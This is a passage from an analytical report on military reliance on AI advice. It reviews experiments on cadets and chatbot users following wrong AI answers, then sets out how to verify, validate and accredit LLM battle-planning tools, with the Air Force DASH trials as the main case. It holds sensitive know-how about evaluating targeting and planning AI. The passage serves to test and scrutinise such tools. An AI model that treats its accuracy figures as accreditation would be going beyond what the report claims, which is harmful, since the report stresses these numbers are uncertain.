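Even these figures probably understate how often people gave up a right answer after wrong advice from the AI, because they appear to include people whose first answer was already wrong and agreed with the AI's. In the practice trials, the cadets were right 77 per cent of the time. If their first answers in the test were equally accurate, they gave up a right answer in about 11 per cent of the trials in which the AI contradicted it (8.3 / 0.77). The true figure may be higher, because the cadets may have done worse in the test than in practice, where the pictures were clear and there was no time limit.

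The results on algorithm aversion are harder to use. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets failed to follow correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent, and conclude that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. The cadets' figure is 229 trials, which would be 89 per cent of the trials with correct advice if there were about 258 of them. Those could all be real rejections only if nearly all the cadets' first answers were wrong, which is hardly credible given how well they did in practice. The figure seems to count everyone who kept their first answer, including those who were right from the start and agreed with the AI. Kahn and colleagues accept that their measure can't separate distrust of the adviser from confidence in one's own answer. The measure gives no reliable estimate of how often either group rejected good advice.

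Both rejecting correct advice and following wrong advice have killed people. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that the ship's combat system had correctly identified as civilian. In 2003 faults in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. The units involved normally left the system on its automatic settings.

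### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and education about AI made the cadets more careful, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets' attitudes fit this explanation. They were more likely than the civilians to see benefits in AI, but less likely to think that AI is more accurate than people.

Differences in skill may also explain the gap between the groups. The civilians were right on only 52 per cent of the practice pictures, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance with two possible answers. Many of them were probably guessing, and a person who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but a score out of five is a crude measure of skill.

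The AI knowledge score did not help explain the gap either. Among people in the same group, those who knew more about AI were no less likely to follow wrong advice. This doesn't refute the curve from the nine-country experiment, because the statistical model tested only for a steady rise or fall. But it does make the cadets' results harder to attribute to their knowledge of AI.

The groups also took the test three years apart, the civilians in 2022, when few people had used a chatbot, and the cadets in 2025. Three years of seeing chatbots make mistakes could well change what people do when an AI disagrees with them, which is what the experiment measures. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap hardly matters because recognising a wing shape requires no knowledge of technology, but that is true only of the first answer, which people give before they see the AI's. The civilians also came from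 nine countries, and 43 per cent of them were men, compared with 72 per cent of the cadets. A group of American students tested in 2025 would have been a fairer comparison.

### What the word "tested" does

A one-sentence description of the adviser's testing affected the cadets more than whether the adviser was an AI or a human. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing. The figures were 6.5 per cent for AI advisers and 6.1 per cent for human ones. The young civilians hardly responded to the testing description.

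In the full nine-country sample, labeling the system as tested raised the rate of switching after AI advice by a little under two percentage points. Horowitz and Kahn found that the label mainly affected people who already trusted AI more than average.

Kahn and colleagues give overall switching rates of 6.5 per cent for cadets and 11.6 per cent for civilians in their text, but 14 and 23 per cent in their summary tables, and they don't explain the difference. In both sets, cadets switch about 60 per cent as often as civilians, so comparisons are probably more reliable than the percentages themselves.

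Kahn and colleagues treat the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration. The cadets nearly doubled their reliance when the adviser was described as tested, which was reasonable, since a tested adviser ought to be better than an untested one. But the researchers decided at random whether each piece of advice was right, so the "tested" adviser was wrong about as often as the other.

A headquarters could easily make the same mistake. A staff might plan a river crossing with a tool labeled "tested" because it passed tests on routine resupply. Officers who have learned to respect testing may then rely on the tool more than officers who have not. They would need to know which tasks the tests covered, and the cadets in the experiment had no way to ask.

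### Officers who were sceptical

In one experiment, trainee officers in Australia seem to have ignored AI almost entirely. For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (2024), Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainees video clips from the viewpoint of a gunner protecting a patrol. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and decided whether to shoot the person who appeared. Some clips had labels like those an object-recognition AI produces, and some of these labels were wrong.

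Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to the trainees' decisions, even though the trainees made mistakes that accurate labels might have helped them avoid. For example, in one set of clips they were much less likely to decide correctly when the person carried a camera than when he carried a rifle.

Dobos and colleagues had told the trainees that the labels could be wrong, and they think this warning may have led some to disregard the labels. They also suggest that people prefer what they can see for themselves. The experiment was small and could have missed a moderate effect of the labels. The labels also named objects without recommending whether to shoot, so they gave trainees less to follow than a recommendation would have.

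Officers further into their careers also express reservations. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The survey used a conjoint experiment, in which people judge descriptions whose features vary at random, to find which features change their opinion. The officers trusted AI for strategic decisions more when it served non-lethal purposes, was more precise, remained partly under human control and was governed by international rules. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission. Lushenko argues that these results contradict the claim that service members defer to machines uncritically.

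An earlier article, *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), reported that service members generally questioned the merits of teaming people with machines in a hypothetical war with a near-equal enemy. According to the version published by the Modern War Institute, Lushenko varied nine attributes of the technology, covering how forces used it, its results and its oversight.

These surveys asked officers about trust but never had them accept or reject advice. An officer can express careful views on AI at a war college and still approve a bad plan at two in the morning. Lushenko himself warns that trust within a military can be partly a performance, because leaders set the culture and subordinates adjust to it. An officer whose general is enthusiastic about a tool may use it more, and question it less, than their survey answers suggest.

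### Chatbots and cognitive surrender

The aircraft experiments used one-line advice, but staffs now use chatbots, which answer in full sentences and only when asked. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested something closer to chatbot use in three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants solved short reasoning problems that have a tempting wrong answer. In a famous problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people say 10.

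In the first experiment, 238 people had a chatbot they could consult on each problem and 121 had none. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, with equal confidence. People opened it for slightly more than half of the problems. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7 per cent of the time and its wrong ones 79.8 per cent. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little scrutiny.

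The 79.8 per cent figure covers only people who had chosen to consult the chatbot, many of them presumably because they were stuck. Across all problems on which the chatbot was set to be wrong, people consulted and followed it about 42 per cent of the time (0.528 × 0.798). Some of them would have given the tempting wrong answer even without the chatbot.

The effect on accuracy is a better measure of the harm. People without the chatbot solved 45.8 per cent of the problems. Those with it solved 71.0 per cent when it was set to be right and 31.5 per cent when it was set to be wrong. Wrong advice therefore cost about 14 correct answers in every 100, and right advice added about 25. If people used the chatbot in the same way whatever its quality, and it was right a share *p* of the time, access to it would change the number of correct answers per 100 by

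25.2*p* − 14.3(1 − *p*)

This is positive whenever *p* is above about 0.36. Even a chatbot that was wrong half the time raised the average score, and uncritical users did better with it than without it. That result depends on every puzzle counting equally, whereas some plans in a campaign matter more than others.

People with the chatbot were also more confident, by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, and their confidence did not fall reliably as they received more wrong answers. A commander would therefore learn little by asking staff how sure they are.

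A related experiment suggests that AI also makes people less willing to admit ignorance. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), 314 people were asked six hard questions about films. Those without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for those who could consult an AI. Wrong answers had no penalty in this version of the experiment, but guessing can do harm in a headquarters. If an intelligence officer guesses where the reserve brigade is instead of saying "we don't know", the commander has less reason to send out a reconnaissance patrol.

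### What a time limit changes

In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave tested time pressure by giving 228 people 30 seconds for each problem and letting 257 take as long as they liked. Among those who opened the chatbot, the share who followed its wrong answers was about the same with the limit (72.3 per cent) as without it (74.6 per cent). The limit reduced the share who followed its right answers from 80.3 to 67.4 per cent. Shaw and Nave counted running out of time as a wrong answer, which may account for some of this fall.

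People's own reasoning clearly suffered. Accuracy fell from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent on a problem for which nobody had the chatbot, and from 51.9 to 38.9 per cent on the other problems.

A much more alarming figure from the same paper has been cited in the debate about military targeting. In *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, an opinion article written after a strike on a school in Iran, Gupta (2026) writes that the odds of following a wrong AI rather than overruling it were about three times as high under a 30-second limit. The original paper does report this figure, but it compares odds, and readers could easily take it to mean that three times as many people followed the AI.

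The estimate that time pressure tripled the odds of following wrong advice comes from an analysis that pooled all three experiments and looked only at cases in which people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. Without time pressure, people followed it in roughly 76 per cent of those cases, overrode it and got the right answer in 18 per cent, and overrode it but got a different wrong answer in 6 per cent. With time pressure, the shares were about 80, 6 and 14 per cent. The odds are the first share divided by the second, so they rose from about 4 to 1 to about 13 to 1, mainly because hurried people who overrode the chatbot were less likely to find the right answer themselves. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.03 to 9.88.

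This suggests that a deadline may affect a staff less by making officers trust the tool than by leaving them too little time to produce anything better. The aircraft experiments had shorter time limits, but the researchers changed the limits along with how much of the aircraft was hidden, so the effect of time alone is unknown.

In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid participants for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they had been right. Among those who consulted the chatbot, the share who overrode wrong advice rose from 20.0 to 42.3 per cent. They also followed right advice slightly more often, so they had become better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. They still accepted most of the wrong answers. Because the payment and the feedback came together, it is unclear which of them helped. Feedback would be harder to reproduce in a headquarters, where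 staff cannot find out immediately whether a plan was right.

### From an aircraft to a campaign plan

The main results are easier to compare once the denominators are visible.

| Experiment | Decisions counted | Took the wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues, cadets | Easy pictures with wrong AI advice | 8.3% (adjusted) |
| Same, young civilians | Easy pictures with wrong AI advice | 18.2% (adjusted) |
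| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | Wrong answers from a chatbot that people chose to open | 79.8% |
| Same, third experiment, with payment and feedback | Wrong answers from a chatbot that people chose to open | 57.7% |

The chatbot users followed wrong advice almost ten times as often as the cadets. The cadets had already given their own answer, and the picture in front of them contained the evidence against the advice. The chatbot users had asked for help, often before they had an answer. An officer who asks a chatbot for a first draft of a plan is in much the same position as the chatbot users, so the cadets' low rate probably understates how often that officer would follow wrong advice.

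Checking a plan also differs from checking an aircraft's identity because the reviewer usually has to find the evidence. The aircraft experiments show whether people use evidence that is already in front of them, since a cadet can reject wrong advice by looking again at the wing. To reject a plan that will run out of fuel, an officer must first think to check the fuel, then find the distances, the consumption rates and the number of trucks.

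A test of planners has to count the individual faults they leave in a plan, because counting only whether they followed the advice would miss some errors. Advice that an aircraft is friendly or hostile is simply right or wrong, but a plan can be sound except for one fault, such as relying on an unusable bridge. Staff may rewrite half the plan and feel that they have reviewed it thoroughly, but still leave that fault in.

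The advice in the experiments was also wrong far more often than an armed force would tolerate in a tool it used, so the results may make people look more careful than they would be in service. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more errors of this kind with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. A more accurate planning tool would give wrong advice less often, but its users might catch a smaller share of the mistakes.

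None of the aircraft experiments could detect omission errors, because participants could change an answer only after the adviser had made a recommendation. To measure these errors, a researcher would need to use a tool that misses something important and check whether participants notice. Omissions are likely to be more common in planning, where staff have no list of everything the plan should cover.

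Some of these differences favour the staff. Planners usually have more than ten seconds and know more about their subject than the civilians knew about aircraft. They can also ask a colleague, whereas the participants in all these experiments decided alone.

The aircraft experiments are therefore good evidence that some future officers will give up a right answer because a machine disagrees, and that how the machine's testing is described affects how readily they change their answers. But the experiments don't reliably show how often a staff would approve a bad plan. Of the 20 faulty plans the tool produced in the example at the start, a staff would approve about two at the cadets' rate and about 16 at the chatbot users' rate. A commander who needs to know which rate is closer to that of the unit's staff will have to test them with the unit's own tool.

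## Verifying and validating a tool that writes plans

To count the faulty plans a staff approves, evaluators must first know which plans are faulty, so testing has to start with the tool alone. The US armed forces already have a procedure for testing simulations, and most of it also applies to tools that write plans. Verification means checking that the builders made what they specified. Validation means checking that the result represents the real world well enough for a stated use, and accreditation is the official decision to accept it for that use. *M&S for Test and Evaluation*, older guidance from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), explains the difference between verification and validation with a model that has to add two numbers. Testers verify it by checking that it adds them, and validate it by checking that the sum is correct.

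A planning tool can pass verification, which checks whether it meets its specification, and still fail validation, which checks whether it is fit for its intended use. Suppose the specification allows the tool to use only the trucks on the unit's list. A plan that sends those trucks down a road too narrow for them would meet the specification but strand the convoy.

### What the US rules cover

The Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (Instruction 5000.61) took effect in September 2024. It applies to models, simulations and associated data that support the department's processes, products and decisions. The services and agencies must verify and validate these throughout their life cycles and accredit them for a "specific intended use", with more effort where the risk is greater.

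The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), Manual 5000.102, followed in December. Its rules on statistics are much more detailed, but it covers only models whose results replace live data in the operational and live-fire tests of systems the department is buying.

Neither document fits a chatbot well. The instruction defines a "model" as a representation of a system, entity, phenomenon or process. Software that estimates losses in a battle is clearly a model. Software that only proposes what a brigade should do may not be, and someone could argue that the instruction doesn't apply to it. The manual doesn't cover a captain who drafts a course of action on GenAI.mil, because the draft doesn't replace a live test. A unit can still follow the procedure voluntarily, and I know of no reason in either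 document not to.

Department policy on AI has since put more weight on speed. In a January 2026 memorandum, the Department of War (2026) ordered its AI office to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. The memorandum lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate and creates a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The board could presumably waive much of the instruction and the manual, although parts of the manual rest on statutes. The Department argues that moving too slowly is now riskier than "imperfect alignment". This argument has some merit, since a headquarters that waits a year for a tested model plans with a worse one in the meantime. But a shorter deadline doesn't reduce the number of test problems needed to measure how often a model fails.

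U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) requires a team led by the Defense Department's AI chief to finish a standard assessment framework by June 2027. The department must then assess all its major AI systems by January 2028. A major system must have at least 500 users a year, among other conditions, so a small pilot at a war college would not qualify. Until the framework exists, a unit has to set its own standard.

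### The intended use and the pass mark

Under the instruction, a statement of intended use must describe the class of problems, how people will apply the tool and the kind of output it gives. "Helping the staff to plan" describes none of these. A usable statement for the invented tool in the first section might be: "The tool will use the unit's own vehicle and fuel records to draft three courses of action for moving a brigade's supplies up to 200 kilometres by road. A logistics officer will check them before the commander compares them." This statement excludes river crossings under fire, where the tool was right only 23 times in 40.

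A general-purpose language model is difficult to verify and validate because it accepts any text, and nobody can test the full range of its inputs. A missile simulation, by contrast, accepts a fixed set of inputs, such as speed and range, and testers can vary each one. The practical answer is to accredit the language model for one narrow use, with a standard form for the request, and to treat everything else people type into it as untested.

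Next comes the decision that the output will inform and the cost of getting it wrong. As in the earlier example, let discarding a sound plan cost 1 unit and using a faulty one cost *k* units. If a plan has a chance *p* of being faulty, using it without review costs *pk* on average and discarding it costs 1 − *p*. Using it is the cheaper choice when

*p* < 1 / (*k* + 1)

With *k* = 10, the tool's plans are worth using without review if fewer than about 9 per cent are faulty. With *k* = 32, the limit falls to about 3 per cent. As before, this assumes that the staff's own replacement plan would be sound. If that plan might also be faulty, the limit should be higher. A tool that fails 10 per cent of the time may be well worth using where the staff fail 30 per cent.

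The criteria for passing should be written down before the test begins. The Department of Defense's manual requires the testing agency to set its criteria at the start, including how much uncertainty it will accept. The criteria also need to define a serious fault. Otherwise, the people who want the tool can decide afterwards that a missing fuel stop was minor.

### What to compare a plan with

Testers validate a model against a referent, which is a body of real-world knowledge. For a missile simulation, the referent can be a set of recorded flights. Campaign plans have no comparable referent, because most have never been carried out and nobody can fight the same battle twice to compare two plans.

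Testers can check a plan in parts. Distances, fuel consumption and bridge limits have known values, so those parts are simply right or wrong. The plan's treatment of the enemy is harder to check. Under the instruction, the Defense Intelligence Agency makes the final decision on whether a model represents foreign forces accurately, but a language model's representation of how a Chinese brigade fights is not written down anywhere the agency could inspect. Developers can reduce this problem by making the tool take enemy data from a file the agency has approved, though the model may still fill gaps from its training. Experienced officers should judge whether the plan as a whole makes tactical sense. At least two should score each plan separately, without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote it, and testers should report how often the officers disagreed.

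Under the manual, testers may not validate a model with data used to create, fit or train it. Buyers can't confidently apply this rule to a commercial language model because they seldom know what its training data contained. If a test uses a published staff-college exercise, the model may do well only because its training data included the sample answer. Testers therefore need to use new problems, keep them off any system the vendor can read, and replace them after use.

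Verification is easier if the tool has separable parts. The manual allows testers who lack data to break a model into pieces and validate each piece and the connections between them. A fuel calculator inside the tool is ordinary software that testers can check against known answers. A simple program can check every plan for units in two places at once, vehicles beyond their range and supplies that the depot doesn't hold, even though nobody can trace a language model's sentences back to a specification line by line. These checks use very little computing power and can keep running after the test.

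### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has tried planning tools in short trials in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The teams, usually six from companies and one from the military, build software for battle managers, who match aircraft, weapons and sensors to tasks during an operation. Nobody presented these experiments as accreditation, but people could easily use their headline figures that way.

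In DASH-2 in July 2025, the tools had to choose the best available weapon for a given target. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that human staff wrote three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI wrote ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense calculated a 400-fold gain from the time per plan. The time taken to produce a whole set of plans fell 120-fold. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave a third figure, sixteen-fold, in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). These figures probably measure different things, so anyone who quotes one should say what it measures.

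The accounts of accuracy also differ. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" and that the errors were subtle. His example, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a weapon with an infrared sensor assigned to a target in cloudy weather. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". Both accounts can be true, because people make mistakes too. But "on par" is weak evidence for the software without the human error rate, which neither Claude nor the department gave.

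DASH-3 followed in September 2025 and covered the writing of full battle plans. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force article by Henley, reports that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 per cent of those written by the human teams, who took about 19 minutes.

Readers need to know who scored the plans before they use these figures, but Henley doesn't name the raters or say whether they knew which plans came from software. The Air Force was more open about a follow-on trial in May 2026. Henley reports in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that operators served as "expert evaluators" while developers sat behind them and changed the tools in response to their comments. In DASH-2, DefenseScoop's reporter saw vendors sitting beside battle managers, and some vendors ran the simulation while airmen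 gave them additional context. This is a sensible way to build software but a poor way to judge it, because the evaluators have helped to make the product and may want it to do well. A tool adjusted to one scenario also needs a new scenario for its final test.

The number of plans is also unknown, but the percentages imply a minimum. If they come from simple counts and were rounded to the nearest whole number, 97 per cent requires at least 29 plans (28 of 29) and 48 per cent at least 21 (10 of 21). Even with so few plans, the gap between people and software is too wide to be luck, provided the plans were independent of each other. The best tool's true failure rate is much less certain, because one failure in 29 is consistent with a rate as high as 15 per cent, and three in 100 with a rate as high as nearly 8 per cent.

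Picking the best tool after the event also inflates its measured accuracy. Suppose seven tools each produce a sound plan 85 per cent of the time, and each is tested on 20 problems. The chance that at least one of them gets 19 or more right is about 74 per cent. The Air Force would then report a winner with a score of 95 per cent or better, although its true rate is still 85 per cent. The remedy is to test the winner again on new problems.

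Data preparation mattered a great deal. People and tools received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including spreadsheets of missile and jammer performance. Ohlund said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* that the company with the 97 per cent score had "normalized all the data", adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the narratives into a form its software could use. A headquarters that buys the tool shouldn't expect the same score unless it employs somebody to do that work every time the situation changes.

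Ohlund acknowledged that the organisers deliberately gave the battle managers problems outside their normal training, under stress, with one hour to solve them. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The 48 per cent is therefore a fair estimate of how such people do on unfamiliar problems, but not of how an experienced staff does on familiar ones. It is still a reason not to distrust the software reflexively, because wars produce unfamiliar problems and a commander who refused the tool would be relying on people who got about half the problems they were given wrong.

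DASH-3 also left the most specific known fault largely untested. The simulation did not fully include weather, so people added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Responding to a closed airfield does not require a tool to know that cloud blinds an infrared sensor. Ohlund said weather was not a primary focus, while SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'* calls it a key focus.

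A viable plan could work but still be a bad choice. It might be predictable, or use up the only tankers in the region to destroy a minor radar. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, described some of the AI's output as "about 80% solutions", a good foundation that needed more work. To judge the quality of the plans, testers could have officers rank human and AI plans without knowing the source, or play both against the same opponent. They should score the tool's highest-ranked plans, since those are the ones people will read. In DASH-2, two vendors each produced more than 6,000 recommendations for roughly 20 problems, or about 300 per problem. At five minutes each, reviewing one vendor's recommendations for a single problem would take 25 hours.

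Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that writing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. Chaining tools compounds their errors. If each tool is right 97 per cent of the time, errors are independent and no later step corrects an earlier one, a chain of three is right 91 per cent of the time and a chain of thirteen 67 per cent. The May 2026 trial chained three functions, using tools from different companies. Ohlund said afterwards that the data analysis was "ongoing", according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), and offered early findings on speed but no accuracy figure. The Department of Defense's manual requires testers who combine accredited models to also validate how the models pass data to each other, because two models can each be right and still rest on incompatible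 assumptions.

The Air Force ran another DASH in July 2026. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes software that showed vendors and operators how each run went. It also describes a plan to move validated tools to classified networks, but gives no viability score for this DASH either.

### How many problems a test needs

A run of 20 sound plans is weak evidence of reliability, as an earlier example showed, and the same arithmetic tells a tester how long the run must be. A tool with a failure rate *p* gets through *n* independent problems without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible, which statisticians call the 95 per cent upper bound:

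*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For *n* = 20, this is about 14 per cent, so a tool that gets one plan in seven wrong would still have about a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score. Rearranging the formula gives the number of problems needed to rule out a given failure rate. That number rises considerably if the tool fails once during the test.

| Failure rate to rule out | Problems needed with no failures | Problems needed with one failure |
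|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 3% | 99 | 157 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

The tool in the earlier example got 57 of 60 resupply plans right. Its observed failure rate is 5 per cent, below the 9 per cent limit for *k* = 10. But the upper bound on its failure rate is about 12 per cent, so it is not yet clear that the tool meets the limit. It may well do so, but it should be tested on more problems.

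A demanding test will also reject some good tools. A tool with a true failure rate of 1 per cent has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 99 problems without a failure. A tester who allows up to four failures in about 300 problems can still rule out a 3 per cent failure rate, and the same tool will pass about four times in five. The manual requires this kind of calculation, called a power analysis, before the test. Testers who skip it waste money on tests that cannot give a clear answer, and some of those tests will lead a staff to discard a sound tool.

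All these numbers refer to independent problems. The 6,000 recommendations from a DASH-2 vendor were answers to roughly 20 problems, and answers to the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. A standard correction divides the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of answers per problem and ρ (rho) measures how strongly their results agree, from 0 (no connection) to 1 (complete agreement). With *m* = 300, the 6,000 answers are equivalent to about 40 independent ones if ρ = 0.5 and 20 if ρ = 1.

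DASH-2 supplies good evidence that planning errors cluster. The department reports that a single change to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90, so at least 20 of every 30 faulty recommendations had the same cause. Generating another thousand answers to similar problems would have repeated that fault without revealing anything new, whereas testing twenty problems of a different kind might have revealed another fault.

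Clustered faults also matter when a staff asks for several plans. If ten plans each have a 97 per cent chance of being sound and their faults are independent, there is a 26 per cent chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰) that at least one is bad. If the faults always occur together, the chance is only 3 per cent, but then all ten are bad and the commander has no sound option. Real cases will fall between these extremes. Independent faults call for careful reading of each plan, while shared faults call for at least one plan from another source.

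The scoring must also be reliable. If raters notice only 30 per cent of serious faults, 99 problems without a noticed failure show only that the true failure rate is below about 10 per cent, not below 3. This is a reason for caution about Ohlund's statement that his team observed no hallucinations in DASH-3. The tools worked from a defined set of data, which reduces invention, but the errors in the previous sprint had been subtle. Testers can plant known faults among the plans to measure how many the raters catch.

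An average can also hide where a tool fails, which is one of the pitfalls in DOT&E's guidance. If a test has 90 problems in clear weather and 10 in cloud, a tool that solves all the clear ones and seven of the cloudy ones scores 97 per cent overall but fails on 30 per cent of the cloudy problems. Reporting the two figures separately requires no extra testing. Ten cloudy problems are far too few for a firm estimate, though, so the tester would need to write a higher proportion of them than real operations would present.

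### Stress tests

The same guidance warns against data drawn only from the middle of a system's normal range. For a planning tool, the conditions outside that range include incomplete intelligence, enemy deception, missions the developers never considered and officers who word requests in their own way. The manual requires testers to state which conditions they varied and which they did not. It doesn't prescribe tests for language models, but the tests below apply that rule.

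| Test | What testers change | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data | Remove a figure the plan needs, such as the fuel at one depot | The tool reports the gap or plans for several cases, and invents nothing |
| Deception | Add a false report, such as a dummy brigade, that conflicts with better evidence | The tool points out the conflict, or the plan works either way |
| Unfamiliar scenario | Use a mission, terrain or force that played no part in development | The failure rate stays within the limit, or the tool declines the task |
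| Reworded prompt | Give the same facts in another order or style, or mention the option the commander prefers | The advice changes only when the facts do |

Each test needs a control, because a useless tool could pass the first two. Software that reports missing fuel data in every case will pass the missing-data test, and software that disregards every surprising report will never treat a dummy brigade as real. Testers should therefore include complete data sets and surprising reports that are true. They should also count false alarms as well as misses, because users learn to ignore a tool that raises frequent false alarms.

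Data can also be present but untidy. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers in DASH-2, said that tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a particular message. He took this as a sign that the Air Force should organise its data better. A headquarters will have misspelt place names, two formats for map references and a spreadsheet whose columns someone has moved. The best tool in DASH-3 should be tested on the briefing as the staff received it. The difference between its scores on the prepared and unprepared briefings would show how much the preparation helped.

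The DASH-3 scenarios included unusual problems, such as protecting a disabled and drifting Navy vessel, which is one of the experiment's better features. But the vendors had received the briefing beforehand, so the data was already familiar when the tools were given these problems. A harder version of the experiment would also change the data on the day.

When testers reword prompts, the pattern of failures matters more than the average score. Suppose they put 20 problems to a tool in five wordings each, and it gets 90 of the 100 answers right. If it failed two problems in all five wordings, testers can study those two and perhaps exclude that kind of problem from the intended use. If it failed ten different problems once each, a sound answer depended on how the question was phrased. A statement of limits cannot protect users from that, so the developer would have to require a set form for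 requests or run several wordings and compare the results. In both cases, the test covers only 20 distinct problems.

### Accreditation and its limits

A named person or organisation decides whether to accredit a tool, and the tests only inform that decision. The Department of Defense's instruction requires a record of who made the decision, the intended use, the criteria, the data and its date, the exact version of the model, and the assumptions, limitations and risks. Whoever signs the record can accept a tool that narrowly missed its pass mark if the alternative is worse, but the record will show that they did so.

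The version number is the part of the procedure that commercial language models fit worst. A vendor that hosts a model can change it without telling the customer, so the same name may come to refer to software that nobody has tested. The buyer's contract should require a fixed version, or at least notice of any change. Even then, the 30-day target for new models would leave little time for testing. If two officers each spend half an hour on every plan, scoring 99 problems takes 99 officer-hours per release, and the fuller test with 300 problems takes about 300. A department with a central team and a stock of secret problems could manage that, but a single brigade staff could not, so it makes sense to do the work once and share the results. The unit that keeps the tool in service must decide separately how much of the test to repeat after a small update.

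Some uses should not get accreditation. Where no live data exist, the manual allows testers to use expert review, comparison with better models and sensitivity analysis (varying the inputs to see how much the output changes). It also accepts that the lack of data may rule out accreditation for those conditions. Plans for a first exchange of fire between two great powers are an obvious candidate for refusal. A staff might still use a language model to suggest ideas for such a plan, provided nobody treats the model's estimate of losses as evidence.

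The cadets in the aircraft experiment relied more on an adviser described as tested, although its advice was no better. The accreditation statement should therefore include the tool's limits and reach the officer who uses it. For the invented tool, it might read: "This tool is accepted for road resupply up to 200 kilometres with complete fuel records. Three of 60 test plans had a serious fault. It is not accepted for river crossings under fire, where 17 of 40 plans were faulty. It has not been tested in snow or under air attack."

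## Validating AI players and umpires in wargames

An AI player is harder to validate than a tool that plans road resupply, because much of the evidence needed to check it is missing. Validating a player that commands Russian forces requires knowing what Russian commanders would do, and there have been few wars in which to observe that. Panda and Reddie point out that there are no cases of nuclear war between states to observe.

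Games played by people are the usual substitute, but an imperfect one. *Wargames as Data* (2023) describes a trade-off between realism, engaging play and usefulness for analysis. One of its examples is the International Crisis War Game, in which people with nuclear and cyber expertise play a national security cabinet for three hours. The researchers vary the scenario and measure how the teams' decisions about nuclear weapons change. They script the adversary's moves to make the results comparable, so no team faces an opponent who reacts to it. League and Dawson write in War on the Rocks that wargames give players a strong bias towards action that runs contrary to reality. An AI player that matched human players perfectly would share that bias.

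### Three claims about an AI player

A sponsor who says that an AI player works may mean that it follows the game's rules, that it plays as people would, or that its games predict real events, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

Testers check whether an AI player plays legally by counting the moves that break the game's rules or could not happen. This count is uninformative if the player picks from a menu, because every move is then legal by design. Somebody has to check each move when the player writes its own.

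An AI player can also follow the rules and still play badly. In *WGSR-Bench* (2025), an LLM-based agent played 16 scenarios against two demonstration opponents, one red and one blue. It won about 19 per cent of its games against red and 63 per cent against blue. In one scenario it lost every game against red and won every game against blue. Some scenarios probably favour one side, so a win rate means little until another player has played the same side of the same scenario. Chess programs beat grandmasters without playing like them, so even a high win rate would not show that the agent plays like a person.

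Testing whether an AI player behaves as people would requires a human control group that plays the same game with the same briefing and options. Testers must also know how much people differ among themselves. If two human teams agree on 50 per cent of decisions, an AI player that agrees with one of them on 54 per cent is as close as another team would be, but the same score is poor if human teams agree on 90 per cent. The control group should also resemble the people the AI player represents, because matching American students is weak evidence that it would behave like a Russian admiral.

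To show that the games predict events, researchers would need to record forecasts in advance for many crises and compare them with what happened. Past wars make poor tests because an LLM's training data includes how they ended. None of the studies below tests prediction.

### The dispute about escalation

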